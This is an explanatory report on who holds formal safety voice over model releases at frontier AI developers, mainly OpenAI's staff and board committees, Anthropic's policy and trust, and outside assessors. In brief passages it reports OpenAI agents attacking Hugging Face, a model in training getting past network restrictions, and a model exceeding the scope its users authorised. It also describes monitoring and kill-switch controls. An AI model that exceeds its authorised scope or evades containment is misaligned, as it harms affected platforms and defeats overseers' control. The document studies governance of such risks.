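# Formal Safety Voice at Frontier AI Developers: Committees, Trustees, Votes, Dissent Procedures and Outside Evaluators

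## What is a formal voice, and who makes the final decision?

A formal voice is a written right to receive information about a decision, advise on it, object to it on record, vote on it, block it, or appoint the people who make it. At frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the decision is usually the release decision, which is whether to deploy a model inside the company or to the public. Over the past few years, several of these developers have given safety staff, board committees, outside trustees and outside assessors a formal voice in it. Their rights range from reading a summary of test results to electing the company's directors.

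Suppose a safety researcher at one of these companies has seen the test results for a finished model and thinks the company should not release it. She can tell her manager, but her other options depend largely on where she works. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets any employee request a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendation that the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, made to management about it, except for highly sensitive information. She can also raise a concern that colleagues broke the framework or carried it out badly, and OpenAI commits to investigating possible breaches. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the March 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for anonymous reports by staff.

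It is less clear who must answer her. OpenAI's undertaking covers noncompliance, so if her colleagues ran every test and wrote every report but, in her opinion, drew the wrong conclusion, the framework obliges nobody to reply. She might turn to outsiders. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four research organisations would work with the company as embedded assessors. But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list.

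Neither she nor the committee that advises on the release can stop it. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it.

### Who decides in an ordinary company

Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive runs the company and has authority, directly or through other managers, over all employees, including safety staff. The board can in principle take up any decision, but directors meet only occasionally and rely on management for most of their information, so they rarely rule on a single product. The chief executive therefore decides by default whether to release an AI model, and a researcher who objects has to go through the managers who control her job.

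A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the full board assigns a subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. The board delegates powers to the committee and can usually widen or withdraw them. A committee of employees may have a similar name, but its members hold none of the directors' authority.

Some developers have altered this structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. This status gives employees and the public no vote, and the directors still choose the chief executive. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that Anthropic's board could fire its chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected shareholders to lose heavily, so long as it had considered their interests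 by a reasonable process. This is one reader's opinion, not a court ruling. If it is right, PBC status protects directors who choose a refusal that loses shareholders money, but doesn't make them choose it.

A nonprofit that controls a business can choose the business's directors, much as a majority shareholder would. The nonprofit itself has no shareholders, and its own directors answer to its charitable purpose and often pick their successors. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and a committee of its board, the Safety and Security Committee, can require OpenAI to stop a release. For the purposes of European law, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns oversight of the most serious risks to a different board, the directors of a subsidiary called OpenAI Ireland Limited.

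### The ladder of formal voice

Formal voice comes in degrees. From the weakest to the strongest, with an example of each:

1. A right to information. An OpenAI employee asks for the summary of a model's test results and gets it.
2. Advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends more safeguards before a launch, and management may accept or reject the recommendation.
3. Recorded dissent. A biosecurity tester writes down why she thinks a model is more dangerous than the official finding, and a named manager owes her a reasoned answer.
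4. An advisory vote. The safety staff vote heavily against a launch. The chief executive has to receive the result and may launch anyway.
5. A veto. A board committee orders the company to hold a model back, and the chief executive cannot override the order.
6. The power to appoint or remove directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, elects members of the board that can replace the chief executive.

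The tester and the staff vote are hypothetical.

The order is rough. A veto can hold up a model the same day, while the power to elect directors may take years to change what a company does, and then only if the new directors share their electors' view of the risk. A veto is also little use to people who learn of a launch from the newspapers, so its holders need a right to information. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the board's safety committee demand reports from management. Under an approval requirement, a launch has to wait until some body agrees to it. If that body does nothing, the model is held back, whereas the holder of an ordinary veto has to notice the launch and act in time.

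It is easy to confuse three questions about any such body: what it may say, whether anyone must act on what it says, and whether its members are protected from dismissal. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a launch, but management chooses the group's members and is free to disagree with them. An employee who reports a danger to a regulator may be legally protected from dismissal, but the company can still release the model.

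For outside evaluators, losing access is like losing a job. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that OpenAI's new assessors have very narrow access and that none can read the company's internal messages, Boise State Public Radio reported. Assessors with so little access may lack evidence for their conclusions, even if they are free to publish harsh ones.

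### How a release decision passes through a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on how to test models for severe risks and which safeguards each level of risk requires. Anthropic published the first one, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers then drew on these frameworks for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A framework lets someone who objects to a release replace "I think this is dangerous" with a claim colleagues can check, either that the model has crossed a published threshold or that a particular safeguard does not work.

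Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold in any of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and "Critical" if they create an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

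Staff describe those safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report, with evidence of how well each works and an estimate of the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and required stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*, 1 September 2026). It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

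The company also writes the rules and can change them. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, two weeks before the Astra rating, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. In November OpenAI described a process in which a model needs one safety review to move from research to employee use and another before public release. Determinations at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 text made the group's review a fixed step for every deployment in scope. The difference could be loose drafting rather than a change of procedure.

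Some of the debate is also shifting to decisions made before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. A researcher with a right to comment only on finished models could use it only after that decision had been made.

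OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU, sets a much lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI commits to withholding the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company must record why, and the conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

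Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, requires approval as the last step of its process. In February 2025, it required a corporate governance body to approve a model's safety case before general release if the model had dangerous capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). A safety case is a checkable argument that the developer has reduced the risk far enough. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are highly capable at AI research. The current text, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), allows public launches and high-risk internal uses of such models only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable.

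On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's advisory step, but how much stronger depends on who performs the function, which the framework's governance section doesn't specify. An earlier version was more specific. A passage from it quoted in *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of developers' frameworks, mentions two councils at Google DeepMind and a Trust & Compliance Council at Google. The approving body has a veto only if the executives who want a launch cannot overrule it. If they control the body, its approval is no different from an ordinary launch decision.

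Anthropic has moved away from fixed conditions. According to GovAI, its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In place of the old conditions, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks.

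That makes objecting harder, because someone who could once point to a missing safeguard and the promised pause now has to dispute a judgement about costs and benefits. A breach is much harder to show when the standard depends on such a judgement. Anthropic also changes the policy often, and issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

### The main developers compared

Anthropic has relied on a named official rather than a staff committee like OpenAI's. In May 2025 it committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, and it says the governance commitments in its current policy are similar to the earlier ones. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* reports that the 2025 policy sent high-risk cases up to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorised the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

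ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the subjects assigned to each of OpenAI's four assessors. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it. METR looks at alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as intended) and at monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce checks OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, and Goodfire analyses models during training.

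Meta, Microsoft and xAI also have safety frameworks, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes in its list of twelve. A dash in the table means that it is unclear whether the item exists.

| Developer | Safety framework | Staff body | Board body | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework; Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board; board of OpenAI Ireland Limited for EU rules | Embedded assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
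| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Full board, for high-risk cases (2025 policy) | Long-Term Benefit Trust; outside reviewers of Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Unnamed "governance function"; councils named in an earlier version | None named in the framework's governance section | None named in the governance section; outside experts as needed |
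| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | — | — | — |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | — | — | — |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | — | — | — |

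## How do committees of safety staff advise on a release?

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how an internal committee advises on a release. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a cross-functional group of company leaders, so a researcher who objects to a launch probably isn't a member. She communicates with the group mainly through the test results and reports that she and her colleagues produce.

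### OpenAI's process, step by step

OpenAI must first determine whether its 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to a model. The framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, and any AI agent that goes substantially beyond earlier ones, even if only employees will use it. It also covers an existing model if its release conditions change significantly, for example because OpenAI wants to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The SAG makes the final decision in unclear cases and also approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm.

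Staff then run automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the "High" or "Critical" level. Because an attacker would try to get around a model's refusals, staff test a version that rarely refuses, with the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. Staff submit the scores to the SAG in the Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them.

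The SAG can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. The scores alone do not determine the finding. For example, if a model scores just above the indicative threshold on a biology test, but testers suspect that the questions leaked into its training data, the group could treat the capability threshold as crossed anyway or ask for a laboratory study first.

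If a deployment needs safeguards, staff write the Safeguards Report. They list the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, match each one to the safeguards against it, and state where the evidence is weak. They have to consider both a malicious user who exploits the model and a misaligned model that causes such harm by itself.

The SAG weighs this report against the model's capabilities and the relevant threat model. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly discloses the change, and remains more protective than the competitor. When an adviser points to a missing safeguard, the framework therefore permits the reply that other companies' models already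 pose the same danger.

The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions, such as a release to fewer customers. Its options do not include recommending that the model never be released. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks. This pushes members towards recommending release with changes. It may also make their advice easier to accept, since a chief executive can adopt a specific fix more readily than a general warning.

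The recommendation and its rationale go to the chief executive or a designee, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", for the final decision.

### Who controls the committee

Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms, which it may renew. Leadership also appoints the chair, who "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate.

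The appendix sets no voting rule or minimum number of members, and it gives a minority no right to send its own view to the chief executive. If six of seven members opposed a launch and the chair favoured it, the chair could recommend the launch in the group's name. Leadership might still hear about the disagreement informally or read about it in the rationale, but the appendix guarantees neither.

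Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its recommendation or asking for another study. There is a practical case for this rule, since a committee could otherwise unintentionally block a launch by never finishing its work. But the rule is not limited to emergencies, for which the framework has a separate fast-track procedure.

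The rule leaves the requirement for safeguards in place. But if the SAG has not reported, leadership alone judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and the board can reverse its decision.

Because the chief executive chooses the members and their terms are short, an awkward member is easy to replace after a year. But he is also likely to listen to senior people he chose, and rotation brings in members who did not approve the last model. Which effect is stronger depends on the members, whom the framework does not name.

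For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations of each risk and its reasoning for the decision, but not the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Readers of the published documents may therefore be unable to tell whether the group supported a launch or advised against it.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI created the SAG in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The chair already had the final word within the group, membership already rotated yearly, and the sentence about the filibuster was already there. Other arrangements were different:

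| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | By leadership, in consultation with the board | By leadership |
| Information for the board | Monthly reports, and each case that the SAG sends to leadership | Visibility into processes, and a right to require reports |
| Information for employees | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary of test results and the SAG's recommendation, on request |
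| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | Lower priority, in favour of continuous testing |

The committee's influence depends most on what the board is told. In 2023, OpenAI's directors were to receive the relevant documents without asking, so leadership could not easily reject a recommendation without the board noticing. OpenAI left out that guarantee in 2025. Directors can still demand documents, but they have to know there is something to ask for.

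The new condition for release also gives everyone more discretion. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could not deploy a model whose risk was still rated "high" with safeguards in place. OpenAI had a technical reason for dropping this rule. Staff measured the remaining risk by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, and the company came to regard that method as flawed. It now examines each safeguard separately. This may well measure the danger better, but the SAG can no longer cite a score that rules out a launch.

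The 2023 document also gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of running the tests, forecasting risks and writing the monthly report. Appendix B of the 2025 version gives that team no role and makes the SAG responsible for overseeing the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader".

Neither version explains what should happen after a serious disagreement. OpenAI's 2023 version includes two hypothetical cases, one about a highly persuasive model and one about a model that was likely to become critically dangerous in cybersecurity. In both, the SAG accepts the evidence, leadership agrees with the SAG, and the board does not overrule the decision.

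### The rewrite announced in August 2026

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company's reason for the rewrite was that its models had begun to approach or cross the thresholds in the framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI said the wider tightening of its safeguards was not solely a response to the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

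The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework did not yet contain such a standard. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal activities on its Astra model until they met stricter security controls, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September, still under the existing framework, and described the safeguards it now required in a post on its website.

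OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by 18 November 2026, so it is unclear whether the SAG will keep its current role. The company has meanwhile changed its practice, and in late September it said it was working on a framework to codify the safety cases it wants for training runs.

OpenAI already requires an approved safety case for any task in which a model acts as an agent, and it runs a central system called Control Room that tracks research workloads and can stop them, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. If it fails, it blocks all requests to the models until engineers restore it.

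Under Appendix B, an agent is not supposed to run without a safety case, but a model can be launched without a SAG recommendation. Whoever approves the safety cases may therefore have more power over research than the SAG has over releases, though it is unclear who that is.

### Committees at other developers

Google DeepMind described two internal councils in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025). Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, which analysed risks from highly capable AI and recommended safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. All three are senior managers, as at OpenAI. It is unclear whether either council is the unnamed "governance function" in Google's 2026 framework.

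Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) describes a process similar to OpenAI's. Staff assess a model before and after they add safeguards, then send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or to their delegates. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives make the final decision.

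Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gave the release decision to a leadership team. After experts from several disciplines had assessed a model, this team could ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. Meta did not name the team's members or explain how it chose them. Under its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI planned to assign each major kind of danger to an individual "risk owner" instead of a committee. This makes it clear whom to blame for a neglected risk, but a single employee may find it harder than a committee to tell the chief executive that a launch should wait.

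None of these 2025 texts lets a group of staff veto a launch that executives want. The other companies differ from OpenAI mainly in disclosing less about how advice reaches the person who decides.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a stronger arrangement. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, used OpenAI's models in its own products, and the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. Microsoft wrote in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (2023) that the companies had established the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4. The board reviewed detailed records in which teams described the risks they had found and what they had done about them.

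In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (2024) that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that the tests had included some results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

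OpenAI's directors did not learn of this from the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), an excerpt in *The Wall Street Journal* from her book about him, an employee stopped one of the directors after a long board meeting and mentioned the breach, which nobody had raised in the meeting.

Hagey also reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Later, by the same account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. When she checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying so.

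Much of this comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, and an untrue statement may be a mistake rather than a deception. The missing approval in India is better established, because Microsoft confirmed it against its own interest. The joint board was supposed to approve releases beforehand, but a test with real users went ahead without its approval. A director discovered the discrepancy over the three additions only because she asked for the documents. OpenAI's 2023 framework, published a year after the India test, would have sent such documents to the directors automatically, but the 2025 version doesn't guarantee this.

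### Evidence from 2026

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest sign that safety findings can stop a launch at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026. It shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

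Somebody with authority evidently took the test results seriously enough to accept a considerable commercial cost. It is unclear whether the SAG changed anybody's mind. It may have recommended the delay to a reluctant chief executive, or leadership may have read the same results and decided before the group met. The Hugging Face attack had also brought OpenAI heavy outside scrutiny, which would have made any chief executive more cautious. Better evidence of the group's influence would be a case in which leadership was known to want a launch and gave it up after the SAG objected.

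The same doubt applies to OpenAI's pauses in training. In August the company said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run, Free Press Journal reported. After a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 2025 framework lets the SAG review models during development if they might pose severe risks before release, but an incident can also force a pause without any committee's advice.

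OpenAI's November account of its safety reviews leaves the SAG's role just as uncertain. The reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient given a model's capabilities and the access it will have. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model, its own alignment and the surrounding system's controls matter more. A model must pass a review to reach the next stage, so the reviews can hold it back. If the reviewers are safety staff whom a product manager cannot overrule, staff now have more power than the SAG's procedure gave them. If executives conduct the reviews or can waive them, little has changed. OpenAI's statement that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG is compatible with either arrangement.

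The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies and of continuing experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to its technical reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The complaint's introduction does not mention the SAG. If the attorney general proves that staff had evidence of inadequate containment, the next question will be whether that evidence reached the group.

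How the group advises on a release depends partly on the people who write its reports, and OpenAI has reorganised them. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams, in what OpenAI called streamlining before a public share sale. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

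An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing the story. The spokesperson said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in charge of separate subjects now do the work, but they disagree about whether those staff are still a team.

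Specialists may know their own field better and be closer to the engineers who build the safeguards. Constantin worried that no single team now sees all the risks together. Some dangers do span several fields. For instance, a model that can break into computer systems might disable the monitoring OpenAI relies on to catch biological misuse. Under the new arrangement, Jain and the SAG are the obvious people to notice such a combination, which could make the SAG more important than before. But the SAG would depend on reports from specialists who answer to one executive, and it has no team of its own to check those reports.

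## Can OpenAI's board safety committee stop a model?

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a model. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general in October 2025, it can halt a release even if the model has passed every test in the company's safety framework. It is much less certain that the committee would use this power. No public account appears to show it stopping or delaying a model, and most of its members probably also sit on the board of the business they oversee.

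### From recommendations to a power to delay

OpenAI's board created the safety committee in May 2024. Board chairman Bret Taylor led it, and the other members were directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

Altman therefore helped review his own company's safety decisions and sat on the board that received the committee's advice. Fortune (2024) noted that his role could attract scrutiny because the safety researcher Jan Leike had left that month and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

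In September 2024, after a 90-day review, the committee recommended that OpenAI turn it into an independent oversight body. Altman and Taylor left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

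OpenAI itself was more careful, writing that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", in a passage Peters quoted in The Verge. That could mean the committee can delay a launch by itself, or that it needs the other directors to agree. OpenAI also announced that both the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, which fits either reading.

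### The Foundation and the company it controls

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the committee with little to oversee. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers.

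The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024. A year later, she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to a revised recapitalization plan, subject to conditions.

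Under that plan, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the PBC and Microsoft about 27%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Although a quarter of the shares would not normally be enough for control, the Foundation also holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company, or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

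Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove its directors. This takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. The Foundation would choose the replacements for any directors removed.

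### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025. Delaware announced nearly the same conditions the next day. The numbers below refer to the California terms.

The committee remains part of the Foundation (term 9). It oversees and reviews safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, both at the Foundation and at the companies the Foundation controls. It can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a model's release, even where the risk thresholds would permit it (term 11). An objector whose concern the framework does not test for can therefore try to persuade the committee. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones. The article's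 example of a lesser danger was a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health.

Term 9 also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. It is unclear whether a launch needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The details are in that contract and in a September 2024 board resolution. Critics asked OpenAI to publish the resolution, which was not public in November 2025.

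On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission (term 8), which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) benefits all of humanity. Unlike the directors of an ordinary PBC, they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, such as the revenue lost by delaying a launch. A director could still defend a risky launch on mission grounds if, for example, she sincerely believed that a delay would help a less careful competitor.

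The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's (term 10). He may observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives everything that management regularly shares with the PBC's directors, plus anything else it shares with them about safety. This right to information belongs to the chair alone and covers only what management has chosen to tell the directors. It would not have helped with the unapproved Bing test in India, which OpenAI's board learned of from an employee in passing.

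Term 13 requires the PBC to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge, when the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee distrusted a safety report, it could in principle use this term, through the board, to obtain the model and staff to test it.

Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board (term 14). Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each (term 21).

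The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California (term 19). The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction at the Foundation's expense. Material changes to the committee's authority also require advance notice, but term 11 doesn't specify how many days. Notice gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but it doesn't let him veto the change.

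California's regular contact at the Foundation is another board committee, the Mission & Strategy Committee, whose members must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year (term 18). The memorandum gives that committee no power over releases. The memorandum doesn't mention a Mission Advisory Council or any other advisory council, so such a body would have no rights under its terms.

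### A release the committee opposes

Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model. The Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that advises management, recommends release, and Altman agrees. The SSC thinks the monitoring is too weak. The terms would work roughly as follows:

1. The committee has to learn of the launch. Management briefs it on safety evaluations for major releases, and Kolter sees the PBC board's papers under term 10.
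2. It orders the release halted, or makes the release conditional on better monitoring, under term 11. It doesn't have to show that the model crossed a threshold or that anyone broke the framework.
3. The PBC must comply, because of the contract required by term 9. In practice Altman, who runs the PBC, would have to tell his staff not to launch. The staff committee's favourable recommendation makes no difference at this point.
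4. If he launched anyway, the PBC would be in breach of its contract with the Foundation. The PBC's directors could order him to stop or dismiss him, and term 8 would forbid them to weigh the lost revenue.
5. If the PBC's directors backed him, the Foundation's board could replace them under term 2.

The last step is the weakest because in November 2025 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the Foundation's directors would have had to remove themselves. Altman could also take his case to the Foundation's full board, and the memorandum does not settle whether that board can overrule its own committee. Nor does it stop the board from replacing the committee's members, and it guaranteed Kolter the chair only when the restructuring took effect. The board could also narrow the committee's powers if it notified the attorney general. The committee is therefore in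 a strong position against a chief executive who acts alone, but a much weaker one if he has persuaded most of the directors.

The committee's power over a training run is also less clear. The only drastic measure that term 11 names is halting a release. The committee's oversight covers model development, and "mitigation measures" is a broad phrase, so it could probably require changes to how OpenAI trains a model. But its power to order a stop to training would depend on interpretation, and the incident that led OpenAI to stop training in September 2026 happened during training, before there was any release to halt.

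### Who sits on the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

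If none of the four members from 2025 has left, the committee now has five:

| Member | Background | Also a PBC director? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning | No, observer |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | No, non-voting observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes, in November 2025 |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes, in November 2025 |
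| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes, in November 2025 |

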